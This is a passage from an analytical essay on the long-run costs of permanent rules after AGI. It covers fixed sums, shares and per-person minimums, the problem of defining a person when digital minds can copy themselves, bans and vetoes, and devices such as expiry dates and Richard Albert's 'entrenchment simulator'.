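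This bias matters most for the cost of policies that a rule blocks, which is also the cost that AI enforcement would probably increase most. The historical cases are better read as a lower limit on that cost. Other kinds of cost are not all affected by the bias. The deaths in Honduras and the partitions of Poland came from struggles for power that a reliable, impartial enforcer might have prevented, so costs of that kind could be lower under AI enforcement than they were in the past.

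## How the wording of a permanent guarantee affects its cost over time

Until now, later judges and politicians have been able to soften a badly worded permanent rule. If AI systems prevented that, it would matter a great deal whether the drafters had promised a sum, a share or a minimum per person. Several groups have already sketched what a short list of permanent rules after AGI might contain.

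### Proposals for a minimal floor

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes one of the shortest lists of rules. Every settled star system would have to respect property rights, not destroy the universe and not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The inhabitants would decide almost everything else. Every spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI powerful enough to defeat anyone in the new colony. The AI would let no further spacecraft leave without a copy of itself. The proposal relies on prevention rather than punishment because news that one galaxy had attacked another might take millions of years to reach anyone who could respond.

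Even with such a short list, they think a code that is too broad and too hard to update could close off moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to update would let dangerous people get around it. They would allow a vote of everyone to add prohibitions. They would probably oppose their own plan if engineers could not guarantee that the enforcer would enforce only the agreed code.

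The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario's rules for settling space include bans on slavery and torture, and people receive claims to resources beyond the solar system, which they may sell. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that the two bans are nowhere near enough, because large parts of the universe could go to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values prevail, and that a live-and-let-live approach has worked better than most other ways of settling religious conflict.

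Other drafts make broader promises. *Human Dignity*, a review of a proposed list of guarantees, quotes a right to resources "sufficient not merely for survival but for human flourishing". Nobody could estimate the cost of that right without first deciding what flourishing requires. The reviewer sympathises with the list's individual points but worries that they postpone hard questions and may have surprising results. *Participatory Framework Creating Global AGI Constitution* commits its signatories to planetary stewardship, inclusiveness and honouring AGI's potential to become sentient life with rights of its own. These commitments are as open to interpretation as Norway's "spirit" clause.

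*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, because it argues that AI systems that gain from trading with people have less reason to fight them. In a discussion of the paper, a co-author conceded that conditions could change until humans and AGIs had nothing left to gain from trade. Permanent rights would then remain in force after the reason for granting them was gone.

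### Five sample guarantees

The five guarantees below are illustrations, not proposals. Each could drift in a different way.

| Sample guarantee | What could drift | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of resources for a protected group | Total output; what the resource will buy | Illinois's fixed 3 per cent pension increase |
| A fixed share of output | Needs; the number of people sharing it | Germany's debt brake, set at 0.35 per cent of output |
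| A minimum for every person | The number of persons; who counts as one | Germany's court-ordered minimum standard of living |
| A ban on torture | The meaning of the word; the cost of detection | Germany's guarantee of human dignity |
| A veto over collective decisions | The number of holders and their interests | Poland's liberum veto |

The first three promise resources, so their costs are easy to compare. Suppose that each costs 1 per cent of output at the start, that output grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and that the number of protected persons grows by 4 per cent a year. If the cost starts at a share $s_0$ of output, its share after $t$ years is

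$$s_t = s_0\left(\frac{(1+n)(1+m)}{1+g}\right)^t$$

where $n$ is the growth rate of the number of recipients, $m$ that of the real payment to each, and $g$ that of output. For a constant minimum per person, $m$ is zero, so after 300 years the cost is $1\% \times (1.04/1.03)^{300}$, or about 18 per cent of output. A fixed total amount stays the same while output grows about 7,100-fold.

| Guarantee | Cost after 300 years, as a share of output | What each recipient gets, compared with the start |
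|---|---|---|
| Fixed total amount | 0.00014% | 0.0008% |
| Fixed share | 1% | 5.5% |
| Minimum per person | 18% | 100% |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows how fast output or the number of recipients will grow. The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two rates. If the number of recipients grew at 4 per cent a year, the minimum per person would absorb all output after about 477 years, and at 5 per cent after about 240. If it grew at the same rate as output, the cost would stay at 1 per cent of output forever. At 1 per cent growth, the cost would fall below 0.003 per cent within the 300 years.

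A low cost is not always good, as the last column of the table shows. The fixed total amount becomes almost free because it becomes almost worthless to each recipient. The minimum per person keeps its value but becomes expensive because the society gets poorer per head. Its cost as a share of output is the minimum divided by average output per person, which falls by about 94 per cent in this example.

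The guarantee would absorb all output only if most new persons produced little. If they produced more than their own minimum, output would grow faster and some of it would always be left over. The example also requires the number of persons to grow about 129,000-fold in 300 years, reaching about a quadrillion if it starts with today's population. A human population could not grow that fast for that long, but a population of digital minds might.

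Drafters could link a fixed sum to an index so that it keeps its value. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments peg a "citizen's dividend" to computing power because most other prices are collapsing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the payment rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for deflation. But an index can grow faster than the economy. If output grew by 150 per cent a year, it would be 6.25 times as large after two years. The dividend would be 64 times as large, so it would take up about ten times its original share of output.

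A fixed share avoids that problem if it is a share of output. Governments might instead give people a share of capital, for example through a sovereign wealth fund, one of the options in Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI*. A fund that owned 1 per cent of all capital would receive 0.4 per cent of output if capital earned 40 per cent of all income, and 0.9 per cent if AI raised that to 90 per cent. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that people's property rights would survive such a transition. If they did not, a guarantee in the form of property would not protect anyone, and so would cost others nothing.

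### Who counts as a person

After 33 years, a digital mind that copied itself once a year, and whose copies did the same, would have more copies than there are people alive today. If each copy had a right to a minimum income, the mind or its owner could claim a large part of the world's output by making copies. The vote that a thin guarantee might promise has the same problem, because a party could win an election by copying one of its supporters.

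A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* pointed out that cloning could easily break a plan to divide up space resources, and the essay's author suggested the obvious fix of treating clones as part of the same entity. This works well for recent copies, but after fifty years of separate lives, two copies may have different friends, jobs and opinions, and a rule that gives them one income and one vote starts to look unjust. Drafters could require whoever creates a mind to set aside enough money to support it, which would limit the public cost. But somebody would have to check every creation, and a mind whose creator had cheated would still need support.

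It is also hard to decide what a digital mind's guaranteed minimum should consist of. The blog post *Minds' Rights* suggests a fixed amount of computing, such as one teraflop per second, because an owner could otherwise slow a mind down until it could no longer interact with the world. But if a humanlike mind needs 1,000 teraflops per second to run at normal speed, which is plausible but very uncertain, this minimum would give it only one second of experience about every 17 minutes, which is too slow to hold a conversation.

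A guarantee costs less if it defines "person" narrowly, because fewer recipients qualify. If drafters protected only biological humans, the number of recipients would probably grow slowly, and the guarantee would stay cheap in a growing economy. But if digital minds can suffer, the guarantee would be cheap partly because it failed to protect them.

### Bans and vetoes

The meaning of a ban on torture can change. This is the first difficulty with a rule that seems to impose no burden because it only requires people to refrain from something terrible. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 1999 it said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously classified only as inhuman and degrading. In 2002 lawyers at the US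 Justice Department narrowed the definition, advising that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injuries such as organ failure. The department withdrew the advice in 2004.

Bans on less emotive matters have the same weakness. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits "national appropriation" of space. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes the current dispute over whether this ban applies to companies as well as states, and whether it covers extracted minerals. Whoever wins that dispute may gain a great deal without any change to the text.

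Digital minds would make torture even harder to define. A supplement to AI 2040 acknowledges that even superintelligent AI might need to reflect at length to decide what counts as torture or slavery, and raises the question of what a negative experience is. One of the scenario's authors replied to a critic that AI systems might be able to solve such problems, but agreed that making them good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. If an enforcer adopted a broad definition, it might stop people from running useful simulations, raising animals for food or putting themselves through painful ordeals. Some of those restrictions could be moral progress, but the founders would not have known they were agreeing to them.

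Enforcing the ban would also require monitoring what computers everywhere were doing, because a person could torture a digital mind inside an ordinary one. Forethought expects that its nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, and accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. Varying the enforcers' designs would guard against a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one enforcer failed.

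If monitoring started at 1 per cent of output and its cost per mind stayed constant, its share of output would follow the same path as that of the minimum per person, reaching 18 per cent after 300 years. If better technology cut the cost per mind by 1 per cent a year, the share would stay close to 1 per cent. With a quadrillion minds and one false accusation per million minds a year, enforcers would also make a billion false accusations a year. Any assessment of a ban on torture should count both the spending on monitoring and the false accusations, but neither is a good argument against the ban, because it could prevent far greater harm.

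A veto blocks more proposals as more parties hold one. If ten parties each have a 1 per cent chance of objecting to any given proposal, and decide independently, about 90 per cent of proposals pass. If the number of parties grows by 4 per cent a year, there are 100 after 59 years, and only 37 per cent of proposals pass. After a century there are about 500, and fewer than 1 per cent pass. A single veto for humanity as a whole would avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on who could cast it, and Poland's experience suggests that outsiders would try to influence that person.

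### Whether the content justifies permanence

A guarantee can cause few problems over time and still be one that founders had no right to make permanent. Hohnerlein, in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), rejects the view that broad agreement among a constitution's makers entitles them to entrench whatever they like. Ordinary laws have democratic value because a minority may later become the majority and change them. In his view, a rule should be entrenched only if its content helps to ensure that the majority's laws are justifiable to everyone. Guarantees of the democratic process and rights that ensure respect for individuals meet this test more easily than cultural traditions or economic policy.

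By this standard, a ban on torture and an equal vote are good candidates for strong protection. A fixed amount or share of resources looks more like economic policy, as Portugal's rule on collective ownership did. A minimum income falls in between. Starving people can hardly accept their society's laws as justified to them, but the exact amount is a policy choice. Drafters could therefore entrench the principle and leave the amount to the legislature, much as Germany's constitutional court has done. A veto for one group is a poor candidate because it lets a minority block changes that everyone else wants.

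The test is useful, but people will disagree about how to apply it. Portugal's drafters believed that collective ownership protected democracy from a small economic elite, and Hohnerlein notes the criticism that constitutional property rights entrench capitalism. A rule can also pass the test and burden people, as Germany's guarantee of dignity has burdened many women seeking abortions.

### Alternatives to permanence

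An expiry date limits how long an obsolete rule can do harm, as the 1808 date did for the protection of slave imports. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* favours temporary arrangements, as does Forethought, but they leave the people who rely on a guarantee less secure. A guarantee that needs renewal every 25 years, with a 95 per cent chance each time, has only about a 57 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. The chance of renewal could also fall. Governments now need their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and if AI takes over those roles, citizens may have little to bargain with when renewal is due.

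Founders could tie expiry to an event instead of a date. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. That would end the surveillance when it had lost much of its purpose, but Forethought admits that nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy.

Dividing resources in stages has a similar effect. A supplement to AI 2040 considers distributing 10 per cent of space resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first and leave each further shell of the same thickness for later. The second shell would have seven times the volume of the first, so most of the space would still be unallocated after the first round. People could correct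 mistakes between rounds and would have less reason to grab wealth recklessly before AGI, but nobody could be sure of a share in the later rounds.

A guarantee with a scheduled review continues unless people decide to change it, so the protected group does not have to win every review to keep it. The review removes the cost of neglect, since legislators must at least look at an outdated number, but it does little about costs that persist because someone benefits from them. Illinois must ask its voters every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and they rejected one in 1988 and 2008. A review also gives opponents of a guarantee a regular date to organise around.

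Delayed amendment, as in Norway, requires an election between proposing a change and adopting it. It lets a country lawfully drop a rule that hardly anyone wants, and it stops a party that holds a large majority for only one term from changing the rule alone. It cannot protect a minority from a hostile majority that lasts. A harmful rule also stays in force during the wait, which would matter more if circumstances changed quickly after AGI. The delay needs protection of its own, because otherwise a governing party can abolish it first, as El Salvador's did.

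If a rule can change only with the protected party's consent, that party keeps most of its security, and the others can pay it to give up a rule that burdens them more than it benefits its holder. But people may agree to a bad bargain because they are poor or badly informed. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* gives the example of post-communist Russia, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. The essay argues that the sale of resources in space should be forbidden, as many countries forbid the sale of organs, because those resources will determine how long people can live. Such a ban would prevent good bargains as well as bad ones, and would remove the flexibility that consent was supposed to provide.

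The constitutional scholar Richard Albert combines several of these devices in what he calls an "entrenchment simulator". It has three parts:

1. For an initial period of about a generation, nobody can amend the protected rule, so that new values have time to take root.
2. After that, the rule is open to amendment, but the constitution ranks its provisions and sets higher thresholds for the more important ones.
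3. To change a highly ranked rule, citizens must approve the amendment in at least two votes, separated by a period such as five years.

Albert's design removes the worst drawback of an eternity clause, since the guarantee can be lawfully changed after the initial period. But the protected group loses certainty, because a large majority that holds together for long enough can abolish its guarantee. The initial ban on changes could also be badly timed. If society changed ten times faster after AGI, a twenty-year ban would cover as much change as two centuries do now.

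Drafters also need to choose the thresholds carefully. Albert's sample wording requires a supermajority of eligible citizens, not just of those who vote. If that means two thirds and turnout is 70 per cent, about 95 per cent of voters would have to approve a change in each of two votes. A rule with that threshold would be almost as hard to change as an unamendable one.

Drafters could rank the parts of a guarantee by how hard they are to amend. They could put the ban on torture in the highest tier, and the payment formula and the definition of a person in lower tiers, which legislators could update as technology changed. This would keep the formula from becoming obsolete, but legislators who could not repeal the ban could still deny its protection to some minds by deciding that those minds are not persons.
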